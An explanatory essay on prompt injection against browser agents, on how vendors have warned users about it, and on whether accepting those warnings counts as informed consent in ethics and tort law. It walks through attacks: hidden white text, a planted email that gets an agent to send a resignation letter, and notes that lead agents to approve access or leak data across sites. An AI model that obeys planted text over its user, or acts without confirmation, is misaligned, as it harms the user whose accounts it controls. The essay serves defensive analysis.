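# Prompt-injection warnings for browser agents and whether they let users consent to the risk

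## How can a web page take over a browser agent?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for its user, often in accounts the user is already logged in to. By early 2026 several were publicly available, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Google's Gemini in Chrome. The products change quickly. OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved its agent functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

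All of these agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them instead of the user's. The makers warn users about this risk. Whether a user who accepts the warning has consented to the risk depends partly on how the attack works, because that determines how much of the attack the user could see.

### The loop and the login

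*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), which tests how planted text makes agents approve access requests, describes the loop in which an agent works. The user gives the agent a task once, at the start. Software around the model then converts the current page into something the model can process, and the model returns one or more actions: open an address, click a button, type into a box, or finish. The software carries out those actions, the page changes, and the new page goes back to the model. So after the user's one instruction, every turn of the loop brings in more text from web pages.

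A browser agent can act as the user on websites where the user is logged in. When a person signs in, the site gives the browser a small piece of data called a cookie, which the browser sends back with each later request as proof of identity. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookies, so the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's own. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in AI and found that all of them could read pages in the personalised form the user sees, though Atlas's agent mode did so only after the user had switched it to a logged-in setting.

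### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. The vendor's standing instructions, the user's task and the text of the page are all part of that one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the model does not distinguish between data and instructions, and that there is "only ever 'next token'".

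The post's title refers to SQL injection, an older attack that many security engineers take to be the same thing as prompt injection. The attacker types a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into an ordinary field on a web form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. This works because database engines, unlike language models, already handle commands and data differently.

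Developers can still try to mark the difference between web content and the user's instructions. They can wrap web content in tags, tell the model to distrust the tagged text, or train it to prefer the user's instructions. Google does some of this for Gemini in Chrome but still describes the model that plans the agent's actions as "inherently vulnerable" to injection. A label in the prompt is itself more text for the model to weigh. Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval, yet seven of ten attacks succeeded. On another version of the test pages, which labelled the parties and described the access request in the usual technical terms, attacks failed in nine of ten runs with the same instruction. These are small samples from one small model, but the instruction's effectiveness depended on how the pages were worded,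 which is a problem for anyone relying on it.

### The wall between websites

Ordinary browsers also load hostile pages, and they contain them with a rule called the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Code on a page from one origin cannot read another origin's data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a user who has a bank's website open in one tab and an attacker's in the next. The attacker's page cannot read or change the bank's page, or read its cookies. Even if the attacker embeds the bank's page in a frame, the browser keeps the two apart unless the sites have explicitly allowed contact.

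The same-origin policy restricts software but not people. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, base this distinction on authorisation. A person who copies an account number from one tab and pastes it into another knows about the transfer and has chosen it. If a script did the same thing unasked, it would violate the policy and the browser would stop it.

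An agent fits neither case well. It is software, but the browser lets it act as the person. It also keeps a history of what it has read as it moves from site to site. Suppose it reads a bank statement and, a few steps later, opens a page where an attacker has planted text directing it to type details from the statement into a form. If the agent complies, the attacker gets the details without any script reading data from another site, so the browser has nothing to block. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that, for agents with this kind of access, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They carried out such a theft on test pages with Atlas in agent mode. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused the attempt, but it was deliberately simple, and the researchers do not take the refusals as evidence that a better one would fail.

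Wang and colleagues found that data can move from one page to another without an attacker. When one page was embedded in another and the user asked for a summary in a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the embedded page's data into the outer page in every run. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other, which is a more ordinary pattern of use, they saw leaks only when a page contained injected text.

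Developers decide what an agent can read and do. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Firefox's AI mode, it received the text of the outer page only when the user pressed a button, and it could not act on the page. Google limits Gemini's agent to sites relevant to the task. Such limits make an agent less useful, so the most capable agents tend to have the fewest.

### The resignation letter

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published on December 22, 2025, contains the best-known worked example. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent, rewarding the model when an attack succeeded. The model could test a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, then use the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the draft before finalizing it. One of the attacks it found worked as follows.

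An email containing planted instructions arrives in the user's inbox. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* shows the instructions beneath the email's signature. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the user can see the email and could open it, though few people study what comes after a signature.

Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The user sees only this request, which has nothing to do with the planted email or with resigning.

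The agent reads the message while going through the inbox for its task, so the planted instructions enter the same input as the user's request. Someone watching the screen would see the agent reading email, as expected.

The agent then follows the planted instructions and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. A user watching closely could have noticed the agent writing the wrong letter. In its account of the demonstration, OpenAI mentions no pause for approval before the agent sent the letter, although it tells users in the same post that its agents should ask before consequential actions such as sending an email.

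The agent never writes the out-of-office reply. A user who had looked away might not notice anything wrong until they found the reply missing or got an answer from the chief executive.

OpenAI then retrained the agent and strengthened the defences around it, and the updated version detected this attack and asked the user what to do. The demonstration shows that a planted email could turn an everyday request into a serious act in the user's name, but not how often that happens to real people. This is because the attacking model could see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose to outsiders, and the company was trying to find such attacks before criminals did.

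### What the user does not see

Several features would have made the resignation letter hard to catch. These features appear separately in other attacks, and each defeats a different kind of care a user might take.

The planted text may be invisible to the user. A November 2025 post by Anthropic describes an email that looks like a vendor's inquiry but contains instructions in white text, which the agent processes and the user cannot see. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas and Claude for Chrome read hidden elements of a page, and all seven browsers read text that the user had not scrolled to. Reading carefully does not protect the user in either case. Attackers do not always need to hide the text. Hossen used two plain sentences phrased as a note about office workflow, with no command to disregard the user's task, and agents without a defence carried out the unauthorised action in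 all 73 runs. A person could read that note and see nothing wrong with it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people, more than direct attempts to override instructions.

The agent may also act while nobody is watching. Much of its appeal is that the user can do something else in the meantime, and in Anthropic's example the confidential emails leave the account while the user waits for the drafts. According to an OpenAI help page, Atlas would pause to make sure the user was watching, but only on specific sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions. Its successor, ChatGPT's desktop "Computer Use" feature, involves even less supervision. It handles tasks in the background and can repeat them on a schedule, according to The Decoder's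 *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months*.

Finally, the harm may surface late or never. People notice a resignation letter, but they may not notice that a document was copied, because the original stays where it was. In one of Hossen's runs, the agent told the user, as if reporting progress on the task, that it had approved an outside program's access to the account. On a real service, that access would outlast the agent's session. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that an injection can put false information into the agent's chat history without the user noticing. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how such information could do damage later. An agent reads a fake bank page and stores the phone number on it, and when the user asks for the bank's number weeks afterwards, the agent gives the fraudster's. They had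 not carried out that particular fraud, which would require only a visit to the page, not an injection. A person harmed this way may never connect the loss with its cause, so users learn little from experience about how common such attacks are.

### Why OpenAI and the NCSC expect no complete fix

OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It explained that an agent may encounter hostile text in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums or any web page, and that attackers change their methods as defences improve. The company also conceded that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult. A deterministic rule, such as the same-origin check, gives the same answer every time. Training a model to resist planted instructions only makes it less likely to follow them.

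David C had reached a similar conclusion in a post for the NCSC two weeks earlier, starting from how the model handles text. Filtering out known attack phrases fails because an attacker can endlessly reword the attack. The post describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Engineers can usually fix one by adding a check, but David C doubts this would work for a language model and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. According to the post, a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

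OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody has eliminated either. The Decoder objected that scams exploit human inattention and trust, which education can address, while prompt injection exploits a flaw in the model that the vendor is responsible for fixing. The comparison seems fair for the attackers, who are persistent and inventive in both cases, but it fits the victims badly. A cautious person can decline to answer a suspicious email but can't guard against text that only the agent has read.

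Defences against prompt injection have improved, although none is a complete fix. Researchers measure resistance by the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants, counted either per attempt or per scenario. They also distinguish the model's own resistance from the safeguards around it, such as classifiers that screen content or actions. Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent in an internal test, and wrote that even 1 percent is a meaningful risk.

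Some defences do not depend on the model resisting the injected instructions. In Hossen's defence, the website receives a list of what the user's task authorises before the agent starts work, and checks the agent's requests against it. The agents still obeyed the planted note, but the website rejected the request in all 70 runs. This protection covers only the kinds of action Hossen tested, and it requires websites to accept such a list. Wang and colleagues built a defence into the browser that tracks which site each piece of data came from. Whenever data is about to cross between sites, it stops the agent and asks the user to approve the transfer. This reduced the leaks in their tests to zero.

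## What have vendors told their users?

Since late 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted in writing, at one launch after another, that their defences against prompt injection may fail. Some of these warnings appear on the screen beside a setting, but others come near the end of a long announcement or in a help article that users would have to look for.

### Computer use and Operator

Anthropic wrote the first of these warnings for programmers. In October 2024 it released a test version of "computer use", a set of tools that let its Claude model operate a whole desktop. Anthropic's documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, warned that Claude would sometimes follow commands in a webpage or an image even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. Anthropic suggested that developers run the tool on an isolated virtual computer with few privileges, keep login details away from it,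 limit it to a list of approved sites, and have a person confirm any decision with real consequences.

Anthropic also asked developers who built products on the tool to "inform end users of relevant risks and obtain their consent". It didn't explain which risks were relevant or what a proper notice would look like, so what end users learned depended on the developer. None of the later warnings to consumers contains an explicit request for consent. By mid-2026 Anthropic had trained the model to resist planted instructions and added another layer of defence, but its *Computer use tool* still contained the admission, almost unchanged, that Claude may follow them.

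OpenAI gave a much less detailed warning when it released its first browser agent, Operator, on January 23, 2025, to Pro subscribers in the United States. It used the term "prompt injection" once in its announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), in a list of defences that described Operator as "designed to detect and ignore prompt injections". OpenAI added that "no system is flawless" and that the product was a research preview. It mentioned that hostile websites might use hidden prompts, but it didn't describe what a successful attack could do to the user.

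OpenAI was more candid elsewhere. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, quoted a passage from the time of the launch in which the company said it expected attackers to invent new injections and called robustness against them "an open research problem". A subscriber who read only the announcement would have got a more reassuring picture.

### Comet and ChatGPT agent

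Perplexity launched Comet on July 9, 2025. No warning to users about prompt injection has turned up from that time, though one may have existed, since a notice on a set-up screen can disappear without leaving a public copy. In the press, SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025) led with the manual tasks Comet could automate, and Johnivan (2025), in *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches ‘To Amplify Our Intelligence’*, led with the browser's emphasis on privacy.

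Perplexity hired security auditors before it launched Comet, so it had reason to know about the danger. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the auditors demonstrated four injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail. Perplexity later published an account of how it dealt with the findings. When it made Comet free for everyone, the warning in BetaNews' *Perplexity releases AI web browser, Comet, for free; security warnings follow* came from security experts. Perplexity has since added a visible, step-by-step record of what the assistant does, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

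OpenAI released ChatGPT agent eight days after Comet came out, and this time it explained the attack. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the launch post, warned that attackers might plant instructions in invisible parts of a page. A successful attack could make the agent share private data from a connected app or take a harmful action on a site where the user had logged in. OpenAI conceded that the new agent's overall risk was higher because it had more tools and would reach more people. It advised users to "weigh these tradeoffs" when deciding what information to give the agent, and to disconnect any app they didn't need for the task.

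All this appears far down a long post. Near the top, OpenAI assures readers that "you're always in control", which is hard to reconcile with the later description of an attack that makes the agent act against its user.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned more bluntly on X that attackers may trick people's agents "in ways we can't predict" (quoted in PC Gamer, 2025). He was telling users that OpenAI could not fully describe the risk it was asking them to weigh.

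OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT agent* gave ordinary readers the clearest explanation. In its example, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check the calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent reads a malicious comment containing instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's website. The attacker could then use the code to take over an account unrelated to the user's request.

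### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic announced its Chrome extension on August 26, 2025, in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Unusually for a launch post, much of it is about how the product fails. The company warned that attackers could trick an AI into harmful actions "without users' knowledge", such as deleting files, stealing data or making financial transactions. It also described a test in which an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. Anthropic's new defences stopped that attack, but the company reported that its overall attack success rate was still 11.2 percent with the defences on.

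*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) credits Anthropic with devoting most of its post and the accompanying support article to the security risks, although Willison had written two days earlier that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed".

Anthropic also limited who could take the risk. It admitted 1,000 subscribers from a waitlist and asked for people whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It advised them to stay off financial, legal and medical sites. The company said some vulnerabilities needed fixing before general release. In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, saying the model had become more resistant to prompt injection.

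### Atlas and Stuckey's statement

OpenAI launched Atlas on October 21, 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), is mostly about studying, shopping and picking up where the user left off. Towards the end, OpenAI wrote that agents are "susceptible to hidden malicious instructions" in places like webpages and emails. It said these could lead to theft of data from logged-in sites or to actions the user didn't intend, and that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". OpenAI again told users to weigh the tradeoffs, and suggested running the agent logged out and monitoring what it does. The post never used the term "prompt injection", so readers who wanted to know more had no name to search for. The Atlas help page, which Futurism quoted, similarly cautioned that OpenAI's efforts "don't eliminate every risk".

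Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, supplied the name in a post on X the next day. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) reproduces much of the post. Stuckey wrote that an attacker might try merely to sway the agent's opinion while it shopped, or to make it leak private email or credentials. He listed OpenAI's defences but called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" that adversaries would spend significant time and resources exploiting. He wrote that OpenAI's long-term aim was for people to trust the agent as they would a highly competent and security-conscious colleague or friend. For now, he recommended logged-out mode whenever the task allowed it, and said that logged-in mode suited narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

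This was OpenAI's frankest public statement about Atlas that week, and it appeared on an executive's social media account. When Fortune asked OpenAI for comment, the company referred the magazine to Stuckey's post (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). Someone who downloaded Atlas without following the discussion on X could easily have missed the warning that prompt injection was "unsolved".

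Willison welcomed the admission but thought it unfair to leave such security decisions to users. He also tried Watch Mode, which Stuckey had said would pause the agent on a sensitive site if the user left the tab. Atlas kept working on GitHub and an online banking site after he switched to another application. This was one quick trial, and OpenAI had promised the pause only for specific sites, so the result doesn't show that the feature was broken. But users had no obvious way to know in advance which sites it covered.

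In the December 2025 post that described the resignation letter, OpenAI also said that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user. Fortune (2025) quoted another line from the post, that agent mode "expands the security threat surface". Again, OpenAI put the plainer language in a post about security engineering, two months after people began installing the browser.

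### The "Elevated Risk" labels

On February 13, 2026, OpenAI moved part of the warning closer to the user's decision by introducing a standard label for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding assistant, Codex (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Lockdown Mode, announced at the same time, is an optional setting that restricts such features. The label marks network-related capabilities whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. Prompt injection is the most common of those risks, according to OpenAI's later help article, *Elevated Risk labels*.

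OpenAI's example is a Codex setting that lets the assistant use the internet. The settings screen shows the label with an explanation of what changes when a developer turns access on, what risks this may introduce and when access is appropriate. This is better than a paragraph in a launch post because the developer sees it while making the choice.

OpenAI put the labels under the heading "Helping users make informed choices about risk". It reasoned that some users may be comfortable taking on these risks and should be able to decide whether and how to use the features. Of the vendor statements to consumers described here, this one comes closest to treating the warning as a basis for consent. OpenAI goes further in the help article, where it says users should turn on labelled features only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them, and offers those features outside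 its standard warranties.

The label conveys little about how large an "elevated" risk is, though, because OpenAI doesn't say what the ordinary level of risk is or how far a labelled feature exceeds it. The label has only one grade, so two labelled features could fail at very different rates. Users have to get any further detail from the text beside the label, which OpenAI says they will often reach through a "Learn more" link.

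OpenAI also decides when to remove the label. In February it wrote that it "will remove" the label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated" the risks for general use. In the help article, it wrote that it "may remove" the label once it determines that the risks are "reasonably mitigated". The change in wording may be unintentional. OpenAI hasn't published a threshold for removal or named an outside body to check its judgement, so a user who notices that the label has gone won't know whether attacks now succeed far less often or OpenAI has become more willing to accept them.

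### After Atlas

OpenAI gave Atlas users about thirty days to save their data before the browser stopped working in August 2026. Its functions moved to several other products. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reported that the ChatGPT desktop app now has a built-in browser that supports password managers and autofill, and that ChatGPT and Codex also work inside Google Chrome. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a separate cloud browser that signs in to websites from a virtual computer on the internet.

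The warnings are now spread out as well. In June 2026, OpenAI's documentation page *Codex Chrome extension* recommended the extension for signed-in sites such as Gmail and Salesforce, and told users to "treat page content as untrusted context". Codex asks before it uses each new website. The page puts the Elevated Risk label on two settings, one that stops Codex from asking about websites and one that gives it the user's browsing history. For the second, OpenAI explains that malicious page content could lead Codex to copy the history "somewhere unintended". The page does not label ordinary use of a signed-in Gmail account, although hostile text can reach the agent through any email it reads. The term "prompt injection" does not appear on this page either.

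People who install the extension also see a permission notice from Chrome, which lists the ability to read and change all their data on all websites. The notice is alarming, but it covers what the extension may do when it works properly. A user could accept it without learning that the extension might follow a stranger's instructions.

For the built-in browser, OpenAI asks users to check the website and approve access when ChatGPT requests it. For the cloud browser, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the company tests for risks including prompt injection, but that its safeguards don't eliminate them. It advises users to check website addresses, screenshots and requests for confirmation, and to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site.

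In late November 2026, OpenAI's general guide, *Understanding prompt injections*, still recommended logged-out mode in Atlas and listed Watch Mode in ChatGPT agent as a protection, months after OpenAI had withdrawn both products. The agent's limits have also changed. In October 2025, OpenAI listed the agent's inability to download files as one of Atlas's safeguards, but it now presents downloads as one of the improvements in the desktop app. Someone who read the Atlas warning and then moved to the new app would be relying on an out-of-date description.

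Anthropic has kept its warning in one place, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. As it stood on November 21, 2026, the warning calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser. Its example is a harmless-looking to-do list with invisible text that tells Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and paste them into the list. Anthropic writes that "the risk is not zero" because new attacks may emerge that its evaluations didn't cover. It reports an attack success rate below 0.08 percent in internal tests of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, medical information or sensitive work accounts.

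The worst outcome listed in the current warning is "data exfiltration", a technical term for data theft. The 2025 post also mentioned deleted files and financial transactions. The audience has changed more than the wording. In August 2025 Anthropic chose its testers and asked for people without sensitive setups. The extension is now open to every paying customer, so customers must judge for themselves whether their setups would have ruled them out of that test.

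### The warnings compared

The table leaves out Google and Microsoft, whose notices to users may take a different form. It lists where each vendor published the text, but a product may also have shown notices on screen.

| Warning | Where the user meets it | Names the attack? | Gives its likelihood? | Worst outcome named | Ways to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use beta, October 2024 (Anthropic) | Developer documentation | Yes | No, only "in some circumstances" | Information theft, attacks on the system | Isolation, no sensitive data, approved sites, human confirmation |
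| Operator, January 2025 (OpenAI) | Launch post | Yes, as something Operator is built to ignore | No | None | Built-in controls, but no advice on injection |
| Comet, July 2025 | None found | – | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (OpenAI) | Launch post | Yes | No | Private data shared, harmful action on a logged-in site | Limit information, disconnect apps |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 (Anthropic) | Launch post, before joining the waitlist | Yes | Success rate in tests | Deleted files, stolen data, financial transactions | Trusted sites, avoid sensitive ones |
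| Atlas, October 2025 (OpenAI) | Launch post | Describes it without the name | No | Data stolen from logged-in sites, unintended actions | Logged-out mode, monitoring |
| Elevated Risk labels, February 2026 (OpenAI) | On screen beside the setting, with a help article | In the help article | No | None in the help article | Leave the feature off; guidance varies by feature |
| Codex Chrome extension, June 2026 (OpenAI) | Documentation, with labels on two settings | Describes it without the name | No | Browsing history copied elsewhere | Review sites, block sites, withhold secrets |
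| Claude in Chrome, November 2026 (Anthropic) | Help article | Yes | Success rate in tests | Data exfiltration | Trusted sites, separate browser profile, manual approval |

In most of these texts, the vendor concedes that its defences are incomplete, explains that someone may plant instructions where the agent will read them, and then asks the user to take precautions, usually by limiting the agent's access or supervising it. The main exception is Operator's announcement, in which OpenAI presented injection as a problem the product was built to handle.

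The most obvious gap in the warnings is how likely users are to be harmed. Only Anthropic gives consumers a number, which comes from its own tests. To judge their own risk, users would also need to know how often an agent in ordinary use encounters content that contains an injection. None of the warnings in the table includes that rate or the number of customers attackers have harmed.

Vendors also describe the possible outcomes vaguely. "Taking actions you didn't intend" could mean anything from adding an unwanted item to a shopping basket to sending a letter of resignation. Most vendors explain that the planted instructions may be hidden, but they rarely add that the user may not notice the damage either. Anthropic came closest in August 2025 with the phrase "without users' knowledge."

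OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users to stop a task that looks suspicious, and Anthropic also asks them to report it. Neither company explains in these warnings what to do after data has left an account, or whether it would tell customers if it found that their agent had been compromised.

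## What would make accepting such a warning count as consent?

The warnings don't say how likely a hijacking is, but a user who accepts one may still have consented, because people often consent to risks without knowing the odds. Medical ethicists have developed the most detailed account of what consent requires, and American courts have separate rules for deciding when an injured person had accepted a danger.

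### The conditions of informed consent

Consent permits someone to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a person consents to someone else's action under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor examine him for testicular cancer has agreed only to that examination, not to any other kind of touching.

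Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list five elements that most writers on the subject accept: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. They don't think the list works as a definition, because a doctor who has an operation can give informed consent without being told anything if she already knows what it involves. By the same reasoning, a researcher who studies prompt injection doesn't need OpenAI's warning to give informed consent.

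By Faden and Beauchamp's own definition, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. Authorising is more than going along with a plan. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't given permission for it, and Faden and Beauchamp think many patients submit to doctors similarly. Someone who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for it and gives another person her authority to carry it out, and she has to understand that she is doing both.

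They contrast this with "effective" consent, which requires only that everyone follow the institution's rules. In their example, a well-informed nineteen-year-old agrees to give her twin a kidney in a state where patients can't consent to surgery until twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, hospital staff sometimes talk of "consenting the patient" when they mean getting a signature. A click on a software company's terms may likewise satisfy the rules even though the person who clicked never authorised anything in the fuller sense.

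Faden and Beauchamp wrote their definition for medicine and research. Extending it to software seems fair, because a user who connects an agent to her email is likewise letting someone else's product do things that would be wrong without her permission.

### One user and the five elements

A freelance bookkeeper who keeps her clients' invoices in Gmail might read in Anthropic's help article on Claude in Chrome that "the risk is not zero", and then install the extension.

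Anthropic has told the user a good deal about the risk, including the example of a to-do list with malicious instructions planted in it and an attack success rate from its own tests. It has not told her how often attackers reach ordinary users.

It is hard to call her understanding of the risk substantial if all she took in is that it is "not zero", which is true of both crossing a quiet road and playing Russian roulette. She would know that something could go wrong, but not what, how bad it would be or whether she would notice. She would come closer to substantial understanding if she had read and remembered the example.

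She is clearly competent to consent, since she is an adult who runs a business. Her choice also looks voluntary, because nobody made her install the extension and she can still do the work by hand. That would change if a client insisted that she use it.

Her consent is the least certain element. She clicked a button to install software, and the article contained no request for her consent to anything else. She clearly authorised Claude to read her email and act in her browser, but she may never have thought of the click as taking responsibility for what a stranger could make Claude do there.

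Even if she had authorised the risk, Anthropic would still have duties to her. Faden and Beauchamp write that a person who authorises an act generally takes on some or all of the responsibility for its consequences, but they assume that the other party acts in a "non-negligent and responsible fashion", so her authorisation wouldn't excuse a careless design.

### Must she understand, or is a fair chance enough?

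Anthropic could answer that the bookkeeper had the whole article in front of her, and that it isn't the company's fault if she stopped reading. Philosophers disagree about whether making the information available is enough for consent.

In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich describe what they call the standard view, that the person asking for consent must disclose certain facts because consent is valid only if the other person understands them. Many patients lack that understanding. They cite a survey of Americans in cancer trials in which 29 percent wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. Nearly two-thirds failed to recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If the standard view is right, much respectable research has gone ahead without valid consent.

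Millum and Bromwich reject the standard view with a pair of cases. A researcher is testing a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In one case, she knows only about A and B, through no fault of her own. She tells a volunteer about both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and he agrees to take the drug. His consent seems valid. The other case is the same except that she also knows about C and doesn't tell him. Here his consent seems invalid. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, so the difference comes from the researcher withholding what she knew, not from his understanding.

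In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) conclude that disclosure mainly protects people from a kind of control that they call a form of fraud. Their historical example is a 1963 experiment at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where researchers injected 22 chronically ill patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. They compare it with an invented case in which a woman called Dawn glances at a clear consent form, gets bored, goes back to the television and signs up for an asthma study. They argue that Dawn's consent may be valid because she had a fair opportunity to understand, which the hospital's patients did not have.

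According to Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person must still understand at least that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. In their example, a patient agrees to let a doctor "draw" his blood, thinking she is an amateur artist planning a sketch, so he hasn't given her permission to use a needle.

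Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as the waiver of particular claims, and also reject the view that it is a transfer of information between people. Tom Dougherty's position is more demanding. As *Contentment is not consent* summarises his principle, a person gives valid consent only from a good enough position to decide, which requires having understood the risks, benefits and alternatives. When a medic and a patient share no language, valid consent is impossible however well they get on, and the medic must instead justify treatment by the patient's interests. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty acknowledges that if patients must understand what doctors disclose, malpractice is widespread, and that insisting on comprehension could deprive people of valuable treatment.

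The bookkeeper's consent is probably invalid under Dougherty's principle, unless she understood much more than one sentence. Millum and Bromwich's account is the most favourable to vendors, but it has two consequences they may not welcome.

On this view, much depends on what the vendor knows. If nobody has measured how often agents meet injections, Anthropic's silence about it resembles the researcher's honest ignorance of risk C. If the company has measured it and withheld the figure, and users would reasonably expect to be told, the silence resembles the other case. Outsiders can't tell which is true. A vendor has good reason not to publish a working attack before fixing the vulnerability, since criminals would copy the attack, but it can describe the kind of harm and how often it happens without revealing the method.

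The account also limits what the consent covers. Millum and Bromwich say that consent changes the two parties' rights only towards each other and only for the act in question. A bookkeeper who knows nothing about prompt injection may well have given valid permission for Claude to read her mail. But because that permission required so little understanding, it covers very little else and can't easily extend to risks and losses she never had in mind.

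### What the law means by assuming a risk

A defendant sued for an injury in an American court may raise the defence of assumption of risk. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), an influential summary of the law, someone who voluntarily assumes a risk arising from another's negligent or reckless conduct can't recover damages for the harm.

The defence depends on what the person actually knew. In a Restatement example, a man recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place, and a stray rocket hits two bystanders. The first had walked up to enjoy the show, fully aware of the danger, so he can't recover. The second hadn't realised the danger, though he would have if he had been reasonably careful. He didn't assume the risk, because he didn't know about it, and his carelessness doesn't bar him from suing over reckless conduct.

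*Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Stein, 2022) breaks the defence into four parts. The defendant has to prove that the injured person knew the facts that made the situation dangerous, knew that it was dangerous, appreciated the nature and extent of the danger, and voluntarily exposed herself to it.

In *Rogers v. Kelly* (1984), the Supreme Court of Arkansas held that a person "assumes the risk only of known specific perils". Curtis Rogers was crossing a street in the middle of the block when the side mirror of a pickup truck struck his face. He admitted that he knew it was dangerous to cross there. The trial judge let the jury consider assumption of risk, and the jury found for the driver, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It relied on an earlier case about a visitor to a half-built house, who knew that building sites are dangerous but didn't know about the open stairwell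 he fell into.

Three judges dissented. The chief justice wrote that a person who jaywalks across a busy street is likely to get hit by a car, and asked, "What could be more specific?"

The disagreement also applies to the bookkeeper. If she knows only that the risk isn't zero, she is like the visitor who knew about building sites in general. If she read the to-do list example and then lost her bank statements to hidden text in a document, the dissenters' question has some force.

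Anthropic could also cite *Grey v. Fibreboard Paper Products Co.* (1966), in which the Supreme Court of California required actual knowledge of the specific danger but allowed a jury to infer that knowledge from experience, a chance to observe, or a warning. A vendor could therefore offer its warning as evidence of what a user knew. But the plaintiff in *Grey* was a machinist with some thirty years' experience, who had worked on the machine for about three hours and knew that nobody was near enough to stop it if something went wrong. A user who has read a help page is much less able to appreciate the danger.

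Stein expects this problem with AI products generally. Early adopters are eager to try them, so a company can easily show that they acted voluntarily, but it will have trouble showing that they understood the risk. A broad reading of the defence could leave most injured users with nothing, and a narrow one could deny it to almost every AI company. Stein would have courts borrow from informed consent and look at what the company disclosed and what a reasonable person would have understood. The defence also matters less than it used to, because many states now reduce damages because of the plaintiff's conduct instead of refusing them.

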